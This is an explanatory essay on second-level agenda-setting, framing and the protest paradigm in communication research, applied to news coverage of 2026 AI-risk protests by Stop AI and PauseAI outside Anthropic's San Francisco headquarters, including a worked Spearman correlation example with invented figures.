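# Second-level agenda-setting and AI risk protest: what disruption makes people notice

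## What is second-level agenda-setting?

Second-level agenda-setting is the communication theory that news coverage influences what people associate with a subject. The older, first-level theory is about which subjects the public considers important. In the 1990s, the American media scholar Maxwell McCombs and several colleagues extended it to which aspects of a subject come to mind when people think of, say, crime or a candidate for mayor. For protests against AI companies, the practical question is whether news reports make readers think of the danger the protesters allege or of the protesters themselves.

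On 19 November 2026, shares in Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, began trading after an initial public offering (IPO). More than 100 people demonstrated outside its San Francisco headquarters, and by half past two police had handcuffed at least four of them for blocking the front doors, as Pho reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026). One of the four was Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI. According to Pho, the demonstrators wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design or train better AI systems, which then do the same. They feared that it would lead to a superintelligence beyond anyone's control. A week after reading about the protest, someone might remember that some people believe AI companies are close to building machines nobody can control, or that the police dragged somebody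 away from a door.

News coverage of the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters described both the arrests and the risks of AI. Pho's headline is about the arrests, and the line beneath it is about the company's own warnings of catastrophic risk. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) also opens with the arrests, then turns to the fear that AI laboratories are using models they cannot control to power their research. The summary of Katsuyama's KTVU report, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (2026), omits the arrests and describes the protesters as "AI researchers and community members".

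### From the pictures in our heads to Chapel Hill

The idea of agenda-setting is older than the term. In "The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads", the opening chapter of *Public Opinion* (1922), the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that people can't see most of public life firsthand, so they act on a picture of it that they get largely from the news. In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press may often fail to tell people what to think, but is stunningly successful in telling them what to think *about*.

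McCombs and Donald Shaw tested Cohen's remark during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 registered but undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were talking about, and compared the answers with what the news emphasized. In *The agenda-setting function of mass media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw explained the match between the two by arguing that people learn about an issue from a newspaper or broadcast and also infer its importance from how much information a story contains and where the story appears.

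Scores of studies followed. Three decades later, Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, in *Agenda-Setting Research* (2004), called the evidence mixed but favourable overall. The priorities of the news and the public tend to correlate, and the news often influences the public. The link is strongest for "unobtrusive" issues, which most people do not encounter in their own lives, such as foreign policy. AI risk, in the sense of a catastrophe from advanced AI, is one of these issues. Many people use a chatbot every day, but nobody has experienced human extinction or the loss of human control, so people have to learn about them from other sources.

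Protesters try to influence journalists, who in turn influence the public. Researchers study the first of these steps as agenda building. Weaver and colleagues discuss presidents, public relations officers and other news media as influences on journalists, and protesters who block a doorway are trying to become another. A blockade may therefore succeed at the first step by attracting reporters but fail at the second if what readers remember from the coverage doesn't help the cause.

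### Objects and attributes

In the early studies, the items on the agenda were nearly always public issues. McCombs, Llamas and colleagues, in *Candidate Images in Spanish Elections* (1997), pointed out that nothing in the theory requires this. An agenda can consist of any set of *objects*, the things that coverage or opinion is about, including issues, people and groups. Every object has *attributes*, the characteristics used to describe it. A news story has room for only a few, so some attributes turn up constantly, others get a passing mention, and many never appear at all.

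Salience is the term for how prominent something is in the news, or how readily it comes to a person's mind. At the first level, the salience of objects passes from the news to the public. At the second, the salience of attributes does. McCombs and colleagues concluded that Cohen's remark needed revision, because if the second level is real the media also tell people *how* to think about some objects. (The word "level" is slightly unfortunate. As Weaver and colleagues noted, it suggests that attributes are always narrower than objects, and they need not be.)

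Attributes have two dimensions. The *substantive* dimension is what someone asserts about the object, and the *affective* dimension is the tone, which can be positive, negative or neutral. In the Spanish study, which examined coverage of local candidates in Pamplona in 1995, researchers coded the two dimensions separately. Coders first classified each statement about a candidate under ideology and issue positions, qualifications and experience, or personality. They then marked its tone in context, so "he is a leftist" counted as negative when an opponent said it and as neutral in a plain factual account. To compare the coverage with voters' descriptions, the researchers asked people to imagine a friend who knew nothing about the candidates and say what they would tell that friend about each one.

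The same procedure would work for AI. An interviewer could ask people what they would tell a friend who had never heard of AI risk. They might answer "companies are letting AI systems build the next AI systems", "the experts disagree about it" or "it is decades away". Each answer emphasizes a different substantive attribute, although a person could believe all three. Protesters have attributes too. Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) begins with Elliot Callender, aged 22, on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. His age and his refusal of food are substantive attributes, described in a neutral tone. A columnist who called the same fast heroic or deranged would change the affective tone but not the substantive attributes.

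Tone is harder to code for AI risk than for a candidate. A negative statement about a candidate is bad for the candidate, but a negative statement about AI risk could mean either that the danger is terrible or that the whole idea is foolish, which are opposite messages for a campaigner. Any study of the subject has to distinguish these meanings, for instance by recording tone towards AI separately from tone towards the claim that AI is dangerous.

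Researchers have tested whether attributes pass from the news to the public in this way, mainly by studying elections and issues such as crime. They have also added two refinements to the theory. "Compelling arguments" are attributes that make a whole issue seem more important, and "network agenda-setting" is the transfer of links between objects or attributes.

### Is it framing under another name?

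Scholars have argued for years over whether second-level agenda-setting adds anything to the related idea of framing. The usual starting point is Robert Entman's 1993 definition, in which a writer frames a matter by selecting certain aspects of it and making them prominent, and so promotes a certain definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. McCombs thought the first part of this definition, selection and prominence, described his own theory. On his account, framing is the selection of a small number of related attributes for the news agenda when an object comes up, and a frame is a kind of attribute or a bundle of them. This would help framing research considerably, because the word has been used for so many things that results are hard to compare. Agenda-setting research has a standard method, in which researchers rank the attributes in the coverage and in the public's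 answers, then calculate the correlation.

Some frames do not fit this scheme well, as Weaver and colleagues acknowledged despite being sympathetic to it. The sociologist William Gamson divided a frame into condensing symbols (catchphrases, metaphors, images) and reasoning devices (causes, consequences, appeals to principle). Reasoning devices are harder than symbols to treat as attributes of an object. For example, "Guns deter crime", one of the frames in a study of the American gun debate, is an argument, and it seems odd to call it a characteristic of gun control.

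Dietram Scheufele objected on psychological grounds to treating framing as part of agenda-setting. In *Agenda-Setting, Priming, and Framing Revisited* (2000), he argued that the two theories rest on different premises. Agenda-setting works through memory, because coverage makes an issue easier to recall and people draw on what they can recall. Framing works through interpretation, because a small change in how a situation is described leads people to use a different scheme to make sense of it. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) made the case in terms of accessibility and applicability. A consideration is accessible when it comes to mind readily, and applicable when a person thinks it bears on the matter at hand. On this view, anyone who folds framing into agenda-setting is mistaking applicability for greater accessibility.

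Weaver and colleagues granted that the two processes may not be identical, but insisted that both concern ways of thinking about an object rather than the choice of object. In a later review that also complicates Scheufele's side of the argument, Lee and McLeod (2020) found that accessibility does not adequately explain even agenda-setting. They proposed "judged usability", in which people evaluate a consideration instead of simply using whatever comes to mind first. If they are right, both processes involve judgement, and the boundary between them is less clear than Scheufele and Tewksbury suggested.

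The dispute has practical implications for protest, as the Mission Local story of 19 November illustrates. A coder using McCombs's approach would record the arrests and the catastrophic risk as separate attributes. But the story also connects them. In its opening sentence, the demonstrators are there to remind the public that Anthropic had itself invoked the end of the world, and Pho quotes the company's IPO paperwork, according to which advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A reader may infer that the arrested protesters are worried about something the company concedes, and a tally of attributes would miss that inference. If accessibility were the whole mechanism, campaigners would mainly need the danger to be mentioned often. Under applicability, a single sentence that makes such a connection might have more effect than many repeated mentions, whether it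 helped the campaigners or hurt them.

McCombs's vocabulary is adequate for asking which aspects of a protest people remember, but less so for asking whether they treat the protesters' behaviour as information about AI.

### Three things that coverage of a protest can do

That last question arises because protesters are an object of their own, not an aspect of AI risk as loss of control is. Journalists can describe them, readers can like or dislike them, and a report of a blockade covers them alongside the issue. Three outcomes are then possible.

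The first is the one organisers hope for. The protest draws reporters, the reporters explain what it is about, and technical attributes of AI risk become salient. A reader who is asked about AI risk then talks about systems that build their successors, or models that their makers cannot control, and may have forgotten that there was a protest.

In the second, the protesters become salient and crowd the issue out. Readers can describe a hunger striker, his age and his sign, but can say little about why he stopped eating. This is first-level competition between two objects for limited space and attention. Pho's article of 2 December shows how this can happen without any hostility from the journalist. Its headline is about whether the AI safety movement is "ready for drastic measures", which puts the focus on the movement and its tactics. Researchers have found a general tendency in this direction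 in protest reporting, known as the protest paradigm. But coverage of protesters displaces coverage of the danger only where the danger would otherwise have had the space. If the alternative was no story, even two sentences about RSI near the bottom of a report on arrests add to coverage of the danger.

The third outcome is that the protesters' image attaches to AI risk and becomes one of its attributes. When the interviewer asks about the issue, the reader says it is the sort of thing fanatics worry about. Only this outcome stigmatises the issue at the second level. A reader may find the protesters ridiculous, and more memorable than their cause, without thinking any worse of the cause, because her opinion is then an affective attribute of the protesters rather than of AI risk.

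The second and third outcomes look alike in news coverage, since the same mocking profile of an activist could produce either. Asking people only about the protesters cannot distinguish them either, because people will express dislike in both cases. Researchers can instead ask about AI risk without mentioning any protest. Silence or unchanged answers would point to crowding out, while words such as "cult" or "hysteria", if they had been rare before, would point to stigma. The two outcomes can occur together, in different readers or in the same one.

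### Stop AI and PauseAI

Two groups will come up repeatedly. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. It uses civil disobedience, such as blocking office doors, and seeks a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than any human across all domains. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. It wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI until it is safe and under democratic control, and its code of conduct requires protesters to obey the law.

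PauseAI and Stop AI have a common origin but split over tactics. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organisation, told Goldman for *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that Stop AI's founders wanted to break the law, so she "kicked them out". Stop AI said in April 2026 that it, too, had removed both men, in 2025. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (2025), police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices in February 2025.

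Stop AI is counting on the first outcome described above. In an undated proposal, the group says its protests are meant to make the public aware that the companies are trying to build AGI while admitting that it might cause human extinction. The desired attribute varies a little even within the group. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), an organiser hoped to draw attention to "the recklessness of AI corporations". This is a point about how companies behave, and people could absorb it without learning anything about the technical danger.

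PauseAI worries about the third outcome. In a statement of values, it tells members that because its concerns are often "dismissed as crazy", they must take extra care not to look crazy and should emphasise the technical backgrounds of many in the group. This advice assumes that the way members come across becomes part of the message people receive.

Obeying the law does not remove the problem. In April 2026 a man allegedly tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Both groups condemned the attack and denied that the suspect had ever been a member, though he had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. Elmore complained to Goldman that people were smearing her organisation by connecting it to him. That connection alone would have damaged one group without affecting how people saw AI risk. But in the same article Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longstanding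 critic of both groups, blamed "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" itself for radicalising young and anxious followers. In her account, the violence reflects on the idea that AI might kill everyone, whoever holds it and however lawfully they protest.

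## Do the aspects stressed in the news become the aspects people think of?

They often do. When researchers compare the aspects of a subject that the news emphasises with the aspects that people mention, the two are usually similar. But most of the evidence comes from elections, and the two can match for reasons other than the influence of the news.

### How researchers measure the match

In the standard method, researchers rank attributes by how often they appear in several weeks or months of coverage. They then sort the public's answers to an open question into the same categories, rank those by frequency, and correlate the two rankings (Guo, Vu and McCombs, 2012, *An Expanded Perspective on Agenda-Setting Effects*).

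The categories depend on judgement. According to Marschlich (2021), researchers who studied news of the 2014 Hong Kong protests used eight substantive attributes, including conflict, responsibility, proposed solutions and human interest, and coded tone separately. Their reliability score was 0.76, where 1 means perfect agreement between coders. In the 1995 Pamplona study, the coders read all the voters' answers before they coded the news. This helped them apply the same categories to both, but they then classified the coverage already knowing what voters had said.

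Open questions let people choose their own words. Closed questions are easier to analyse, and *Measuring public opinion formation* compared the two in an experiment and found that rating scales added precision. For AI risk, the open question still seems safer to ask first, because asking people how strongly they associate AI risk with strange protesters suggests the association to them.

Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose researchers take a month of AI news published during a run of blockades and code it for five attributes. They then ask the public what comes to mind about AI.

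| Attribute (invented data) | News rank | Public rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Jobs | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Protesters' conduct | 1 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| Company conduct | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |

The squared differences sum to 34. Spearman's rho, the usual correlation for rankings, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where Σd² is that sum and n is the number of attributes. This gives 1 − (6 × 34)/(5 × 24) = −0.7. Identical rankings would give +1 and exactly reversed ones −1, so the two rankings here are largely reversed. In this invented month, the news focused on protesters while the public thought about jobs.

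The correlation of −0.7 is weak evidence because it is based on only five attributes, though a campaigner might find it reassuring. Five attributes can be ordered in 120 ways, and 14 of those would give −0.7 or lower, so chance alone would produce such a result about 12% of the time. A positive correlation would have to reach +0.9 to pass the usual 5% threshold, even in a one-sided test. Small changes in the ranking can also change the result a lot. If the public had put protesters' conduct first and jobs last, and nothing else had changed, the correlation would have been +0.5. Interviewing more people would make the public ranking more accurate, but there would still be only five attributes. Ranks also don't show how far apart the attributes are, since first and second place could differ by one mention or a thousand.

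### Spanish candidates and an Indiana lake

The Pamplona study was one of the first designed to test the second level, and its results were mixed. McCombs and colleagues interviewed 299 voters just after the election and compared their descriptions of the candidates with the previous fortnight of news and advertising. Of 16 correlations, seven were significant at a lenient 10% level, where chance would normally produce one or two. Newspapers were the better match for voters' descriptions of the parliamentary candidates, and television news was the better match for the candidates for mayor. The match was closer for tone than for substance. Four of the six correlations for tone were significant, the highest at +0.88, compared with three of the ten for substance, the highest at +0.57.

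Personality made up 68% of voters' substantive descriptions of the parliamentary candidates, but only about 32% of those in newspaper stories and 30% of those in television news. The researchers compared 15 items, one for each combination of five parties and three kinds of attribute, so part of the match between voters and the news may reflect which parties' candidates they talked about rather than how they described them.

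The results were stronger the following year. McCombs, López-Escobar and Llamas (2000), in *Setting the Agenda of Attributes in the 1996 Spanish General Election*, compared voters' descriptions of three party leaders with those in seven media. The median of the 21 correlations was +0.72. This time they combined substance and tone, so positive and negative remarks about a leader's integrity fell into different categories. Weaver and colleagues give medians of +0.81 for national newspapers and +0.44 for televised political advertisements.

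To test whether each newspaper matched the voters only because all the media resembled each other, the researchers controlled for the other six media in each comparison. The median barely changed, to +0.73. However, six controls are a lot for only 15 categories, and they can't remove the effect of experiences that reporters and voters share, such as having watched the same man perform badly in a debate.

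It is unclear whether tone passes from the news to the public as readily as substance does. In the 1994 race for mayor of Taipei, King found the opposite of the Pamplona pattern. The newspapers' emphasis matched the substance of voters' descriptions of the candidates, but voters' age, party, education and ethnicity predicted their favourable or unfavourable ratings better than media exposure did. If Taipei is a better guide than Pamplona, newspaper readers could learn that AI protesters chain themselves to doors without adopting the reporter's opinion of it.

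Researchers have studied candidates much more than issues. McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, calls the public's images of political figures the most obvious examples of attribute agenda-setting. Campaigns are convenient to study because they are short and most voters never meet the candidates. AI risk is an issue, so the smaller body of research on issues is more relevant. McCombs reports correlations of +0.60 for social welfare in the 2000 American election, +0.78 for eight aspects of global environmental problems among Tokyo residents, and +0.71 for six aspects of a plan to build a large lake in Indiana. The Indiana correlation is based on only six items, and chance would produce one that high about one time in fifteen.

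Benton and Frazier's study of the American economy in the 1970s is closer to what campaigners need to know, because it covered arguments as well as topics. They found that newspapers and the public emphasized similar economic problems, causes and proposed solutions (+0.81), and similar reasons for and against those solutions (+0.68). They found no such match for television news. If the finding holds for AI, newspaper readers could absorb the argument that systems which build their successors might escape control, while television viewers might remember only that someone was worried about AI.

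People may also judge an issue by the attributes they absorb from the news, an effect known as priming. In 2002 Sei-Hill Kim, Dietram Scheufele and James Shanahan compared survey responses with newspaper coverage of a local development plan in Ithaca, New York. They found that the aspects the newspaper stressed became more salient and counted for more in people's evaluation of the plan. *Attribute Agenda Setting, Priming and the Media's Influence on How to Think* reports the same pattern for television news about a South Korean government plan to move the administrative capital. In both places people were judging a concrete proposal with local costs and benefits. A ban on RSI is also a proposal, and someone who has mainly read about protesters blocking doors may judge the ban by whether she approves of that tactic.

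### Does the coverage cause the match?

Influence could run the other way, because editors might stress what their readers already care about and readers might choose newspapers that share their opinions. McCombs and colleagues conceded that the +0.88 correlation in Pamplona could reflect this kind of selective exposure. They also found that 62% of people who read most or all of the newspapers' political coverage agreed that the regional elections were a "trial run" for the national ones, compared with 49% of lighter readers. The newspapers had often described the elections that way. Their coverage may have influenced readers, or people who follow politics closely may be more likely to see the elections as a trial run regardless of the coverage.

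Timing provides a little evidence that coverage influences voters. In the 1976 American presidential campaign, researchers compared the *Chicago Tribune*'s descriptions of Jimmy Carter and Gerald Ford with the descriptions that Illinois voters gave later, and the median correlation was +0.70. Showing that the newspaper influenced voters would also require a weaker correlation between the voters' earlier descriptions and the newspaper's later ones. In the Democratic primaries that year, the match between *Newsweek*'s sketches of the contenders and New York Democrats' descriptions of them rose from +0.64 in mid-February to +0.83 in late March, which looks like voters learning from the coverage. *Candidate image in election campaigns* describes a similar pattern in Israel in 2006, where three surveys during the campaign found that opinion rose and fell with the attributes that newspapers emphasised.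 But a scandal or a good speech could have changed both the coverage and voters' opinions.

Experiments can rule out these alternatives by controlling what people see. In *Candidate Image Attributes*, Kiousis, Bantimaroudis and Ban (1999) ran two experiments that varied how media portrayals described politicians' personalities and qualifications. People's impressions of the politicians' personalities mirrored the portrayals. This is the best evidence that attributes can pass from the news to the audience, though participants were given material they might have skipped at home. The portrayals of personality did not make the candidate more salient overall. A vivid profile of a hunger striker might therefore change how readers picture him without making him or his cause more prominent in their minds.

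A field experiment provides evidence for the first level of agenda-setting. When a group of mostly small news outlets published stories on chosen policy areas, social media posts about those areas rose by 19.4% on the first day after publication. That is a large effect on what people discuss, but it doesn't show which aspects they discussed.

Wanta and Ghanem's meta-analysis of agenda-setting studies, cited by Guo, Vu and McCombs, found a mean correlation of +0.53. *Sixty years of quantitative communication research summarized*, which covers 149 meta-analyses, found a mean effect of only 0.21. Agenda-setting looks unusually powerful partly because its researchers usually correlate the media's list with the public's, rather than comparing individual people. In Pamplona, a voter who never opened a newspaper counted as much towards the public's list as one who read every page, and the totals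 hid much of the variation between individuals.

In *What makes gun violence a (less) prominent issue?*, Guo, Mays and colleagues (2019) studied individuals instead. They surveyed 1,039 Americans twice during the 2018 midterm elections, asked how often each person used 25 news outlets, and counted the stories about gun violence that each outlet published between that person's two interviews. People more exposed to these stories in mainstream outlets came to think the issue more important, after allowing for their earlier opinion, but the standardised coefficient was only about 0.10. This is a more realistic guide than a correlation between lists to how much one reader is likely to change in a few weeks, though the two figures aren't directly comparable.

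Their method also takes account of the objection that the news no longer has a single agenda. If one person reads the *New York Times* and another reads Breitbart, an average of all coverage describes what neither of them saw. However, Vargo and Guo (2017), in *Networks, Big Data, and Intermedia Agenda Setting*, found that American online media in 2015 had very similar agendas, although partisan sites tended to lead and the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* were more likely to follow. But 2015 is a long time ago in online media, and protesters now publish their own videos. Someone who watches a video of a blockade, with a stranger's joke as the caption, may never read the newspaper report. A researcher who counts only newspaper stories would attribute that person's impression of the protest to the wrong source.

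People also learn from their own lives. In *Agenda-Setting with Local and National Issues*, Palmgreen and Clarke found weaker agenda-setting for local political problems than for national ones. They had expected this because people can observe local problems directly and discuss them with neighbours, and because the media cover national problems more heavily. In the invented example above, the public put jobs first although the news put them fourth, perhaps because people had seen how a chatbot affected a colleague's work. Loss of control is harder to observe directly, so the news can do more to shape how people picture it.

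More room does not guarantee an effect, because people must also care. McCombs explains differences between individuals by their "need for orientation", which is high when a subject seems both relevant and uncertain. In one study, the correlation between newspapers' issue priorities and readers' own was +0.29 among people with a low need and +0.68 among those with a high need. McCombs's favourite counterexample is the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal, which dominated the news for months while most Americans refused to judge the president by it. People who think AI catastrophe is science fiction may be just as hard to influence. Walgrave (2009), however, based an online experiment with about 4,000 Belgians on nearly the opposite expectation, that coverage would most affect people who had thought an issue fairly unimportant and did not expect to see it in the news. A hunger strike outside a software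 company would be unexpected news of this kind for most people.

Coverage may also affect how strongly people feel before it affects much else. Kiousis and McCombs (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Effects and Attitude Strength*, counted 1,246 stories about 11 American political figures in the months before the 1996 election and compared the totals with a national survey of 1,714 people. The median correlation with coverage was +0.58 for the share of people who recognised a figure, +0.81 for the share who held a non-neutral opinion, and +0.70 for the share who chose the very top or bottom of a 100-point scale.

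When Kiousis and McCombs held the share of non-neutral opinions constant, the link between coverage and recognition fell to about zero. They took this as support for the view that people form opinions first and salience follows. Eleven politicians are too few to settle the order, and people who did not recognise a name could not rate it, so the measures of opinion and recognition overlapped. The study also concerned objects (the politicians) rather than attributes. Still, heavy coverage of Stop AI could plausibly give more people a firm opinion of the group, for or against, before they can say what it wants.

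### When one aspect makes the whole issue matter more

In Texas, the share of people who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third between 1992 and 1994, while the crime rate was falling. Weaver and colleagues recount Salma Ghanem's finding that public concern followed the amount of crime coverage in Texas newspapers, with a correlation of +0.70 over two and a half years. The falling crime rate makes it hard to argue that crime itself drove both the coverage and the concern.

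Ghanem then found that public concern correlated at +0.78 with stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person, and at +0.73 with stories about crime in Texas. Texans worried about a nearby robbery in broad daylight, but not much about gang fights in New York. Closeness to the reader's own life was thus a compelling argument in McCombs's sense.

The evidence for this idea is weaker than its name suggests. The difference between correlations of +0.70 and +0.78 is small, and McCombs and colleagues had earlier described such stories as having the same strength of effect as crime coverage as a whole. Also, two trends that rise over the same couple of years will correlate even if neither affects the other.

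Tone can also make an issue seem less important. During the 1990 German election, the tabloid *Bild* published more and more stories about the former East Germany, nearly all of them very optimistic. The more people read *Bild*, the less important they later considered East Germany's problems. Researchers later extended the idea of compelling arguments to emotional tone. They studied coverage of whether climate change exists, what its effects are and how to solve it, and found that positive and negative emotion, anger and sadness in the coverage strongly influenced how much priority the public gave the issue.

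Guo, Mays and colleagues objected that researchers usually identify a compelling argument after the fact, by seeing which attribute worked, so no result could count against the hypothesis. They tried to specify one in advance. They predicted that episodic stories, which cover a single incident or person, would make an issue seem more important by arousing emotion, and that thematic stories, which cover the wider context, would not. Neither kind had an effect on the public as a whole. Among conservatives, episodic stories made gun violence seem more important when they appeared in mainstream outlets but less important when they appeared in conservative ones. These differences came from open questions about subgroups rather than from the main hypothesis, so they need to be replicated before anyone bases a media strategy on them.

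A hunger strike makes a very episodic news story, because reporters can describe one person, how long he has gone without food and what his mother thinks. Ghanem's evidence suggests that the story would make AI risk seem more important to readers if it made the danger feel close to their own lives. But the striker's suffering feels closer to them than the danger he describes, so they might be moved by him and still rank AI risk below the price of petrol.

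### From lists to networks

A ranking of attributes leaves out how people connect them. Guo, Vu and McCombs proposed that people store information in a network, where thinking of one item brings connected items to mind. They also proposed that the news can strengthen a connection by repeatedly mentioning two items together. In their example, if the news always reports the Iraq War and the September 11 attacks together, audiences will tend to associate them, even if no reporter claims that one led to the other.

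To test this, researchers replace each ranking with a grid. In a study of the 2002 elections in Texas, the rows and columns were the same ten attributes, such as a candidate's experience or morality, and each cell held the number of newspaper articles that mentioned both attributes. Experience and competence, for example, appeared together in nine articles. In a second grid, based on the answers of 417 Austin residents, the same pair appeared together 50 times. The correlation between the two grids was +0.67.

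Two attributes that each come up often will also come up together often, even if nobody connects them, so this result doesn't prove that connections pass from the news to the public. The older method had given almost the same figure, +0.65, for the same data. The problem is worse in a national study of issues from 2009 to 2011, which found correlations between +0.54 and +0.85. It treated two issues as connected if both were prominent in the same weekly report on news coverage or in the same monthly poll. One person might have told the pollster about health care and another about the wars, without either of them connecting the two.

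A study of the 2010 election for governor of Texas came closer to measuring what people had in mind. Respondents wrote down up to five statements about each candidate and drew lines between those they thought were connected. The network formed by these connections had a correlation of +0.71 with the local newspaper's network. This is still a correlation from a single campaign, with all the causal problems described above.

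### If AI risk and "strange protesters" keep appearing together

Suppose that for a year most stories about AI risk also describe strange protesters. If people simply link each attribute to the same object as in the news, they will think of the protesters as strange, but they won't think of the idea of AI risk that way unless journalists also present it as strange.

To test the compelling-arguments hypothesis, a researcher would measure how important people think AI risk is. News of a hunger strike could raise that importance if the protester's willingness to starve makes the danger seem urgent, or lower it if the story reads as comedy. The hypothesis doesn't predict which, so the researcher would have to commit to a prediction before looking at the polls.

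In the network model, repetition is enough to form a link, so even respectful stories could lead people to think of protesters whenever they hear about AI risk. This is the least comfortable prediction for campaigners. But the model is little help in working out what the link means to a reader. One reader may connect the two because he thinks only eccentrics worry about AI, and another because she thinks the danger is serious enough to make people stop eating. Asking people to draw their own maps of AI risk would help to distinguish these readers, particularly if they were also asked to write a few words along each line.

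## What do news reports of disruptive protest usually stress?

News reports usually stress what the protesters did, whom they inconvenienced and how the police responded, and give much less space to the protesters' reasons. Researchers call this tendency the protest paradigm. It is far from universal, and it partly reflects the disruption these protests do cause.

### The protest paradigm

In 1984 the communication scholars Joseph Man Chan and Chin-Chuan Lee borrowed the word "paradigm" from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. They argued that journalists share an outlook that directs their attention to some parts of a protest and away from others. In 1992 Douglas McLeod and James Hertog named the resulting routine the "protest paradigm", as Gruber recounts in *Troublemakers in the Streets?* (2021).

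McLeod (2007), in *News Coverage and Social Protest*, divides the protest paradigm into five parts. Reporters present the protest as a crime story, a riot or a carnival more often than as a debate. They rely on officials for information. They invoke public opinion, rarely by citing polls and more often by generalising, by pointing out which laws and norms the protesters are breaking, or by asking bystanders, who are unlikely to be sympathetic because they haven't joined in. They delegitimise the protest by leaving out its meaning and context, so that it looks pointless or even irrational, or by judging it a failure. And they demonise the protesters by dwelling on threats and on harms such as blocked traffic and the cost of policing.

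McLeod and Hertog also listed some common storylines. Reporters portray protesters as odd in the "freak show" and as childish or naive in the "romper room", and they warn the public about coming trouble in the "storm watch". Later researchers have mostly coded stories into four frames: riot (violence and damage), confrontation (protesters against police), spectacle (drama, crowds, costumes) and debate (demands and reasons).

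In agenda-setting terms, the riot, confrontation and spectacle frames supply attributes of the protesters, and only the debate frame supplies attributes of the issue. Coverage that follows the paradigm therefore tends to leave little room for the issue. Worse, a reader who learns that a man chained himself to an office door, but not why, may conclude that he had no good reason.

McLeod and Hertog proposed that coverage follows the paradigm more closely the more radical a group is, either in the change it wants or in the norms it breaks to get it. Stop AI is radical on both counts. PauseAI obeys the law, but its demand is almost as sweeping, so the theory predicts that its coverage will be milder than Stop AI's but not friendly.

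### Why reporters write these stories

Reporters need not be hostile to protesters to focus on arrests and clashes with police. A reporter at a blockade has a deadline and needs an event, and the arrests are new that day, while the argument about AI has been going on for years. Clashes with police make "dramatic, easy-to-read stories", according to RJI's *Breaking away from the 'protest paradigm'*. They also make good pictures. The police can supply the number of arrests, and a company's press office can supply a statement. McLeod adds that official sources lend a story prestige and let the reporter look objective.

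Protesters learn that dramatic acts get them noticed. McLeod recalls that the media in Minneapolis largely ignored an anti-pornography movement until demonstrators ransacked an adult bookshop. Local anarchists got attention when they impaled a Pillsbury doughboy, demolished a television set and smashed the windows of a Marine recruiting station. The reports were harsh in both cases. McLeod calls this a double bind, because the media ignore a group that stays quiet, but the coverage it gets for doing something dramatic discredits it.

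Other scholars blame power rather than routine. They argue that economic and political elites shape what journalists treat as reasonable, or that media companies avoid upsetting advertisers and other valuable connections. The two explanations are hard to separate, but Gruber found that British newspaper reports were more likely to present a protest as legitimate the later they appeared after it began. This fits the routine explanation better, because deadline pressure eases after a few days while advertisers' interests stay the same.

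In *Triggering the Protest Paradigm*, Lee (2014) analysed 1,767 articles about local protests published in four Hong Kong newspapers between 2001 and 2012. Coders recorded whether each article mentioned disruption or violence, whom it quoted, and whether bystanders and other outside sources praised or criticised the protest. About a quarter of the articles that quoted anyone quoted only protesters. These articles tended to be short, which suggests that rushed reporters are not always hostile to protesters. Articles that included a reply from the protest's target were more likely to mention disruption or violence, and protesters made up a smaller share of the people quoted. An AI company that answers reporters' calls promptly may therefore get better coverage than one that stays silent.

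Lee also tested the effect of radical tactics, which he defined to include hunger strikes, labour strikes, burning objects and disrupting the target's activities. Articles about radical protests mentioned disruption or violence more often and included more negative comments from outsiders. The second result is more informative, because the first is partly true by definition, as Lee more or less concedes. A report of a disruptive protest can hardly avoid mentioning disruption. Hunger strikes appeared in only 2.8% of the articles, or about 50, so the study provides little evidence about how newspapers treat them in particular. Together, all the factors Lee measured explained only about 5% of the variation in whether an article mentioned disruption or violence.

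### How common is it?

Most studies of the paradigm examine one movement over a few weeks or months. Gruber instead collected 27,496 articles about domestic protest from eight British national newspapers between 1992 and 2017. He coded 500 by hand for small elements, such as who appeared as the cause of a problem, and used factor analysis to find which elements tended to occur together. He then trained a computer to detect the resulting seven frames in the remaining articles.

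About 60% of the articles contained at least one frame that undermined the protesters. The most common, in 35% of articles, presented them as a fringe at odds with ordinary morals or as one side in a running feud. About 39% of articles contained a frame that supported the protesters, and many contained both kinds. The frame of most interest to campaigners, which presents the protesters' cause and grievances, rose from 20% of articles in 1992 to 45% in 2016. The share with undermining frames did not fall over that period, so newspapers seem to have added explanation without dropping the disapproval. The computer was least reliable on the cause frame, where it matched the hand coding in 77% of test articles, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

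If this is typical, the average British newspaper story about a protest gives readers some information about the cause. But that average includes large marches and long-running national disputes. Stories about a dozen people outside an office, with a demand most readers have never heard of, might explain the cause much less.

### Climate protest

Climate groups are a closer comparison for AI protesters. They too warn of a danger that scientists can describe but most people can't easily see, and they have split between lawful and disruptive tactics.

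Gardham's *Telling the 'Truth'* examines British coverage of climate protest in autumn 2019, when the youth movement Fridays for Future held a huge and mostly lawful strike and Extinction Rebellion disrupted London for two weeks. She coded more than 4,000 excerpts from the *Guardian*, BBC Online, the *Daily Telegraph*, the *Daily Mail* and the groups' own press releases. Only 3% of the news excerpts conveyed the protesters' underlying message.

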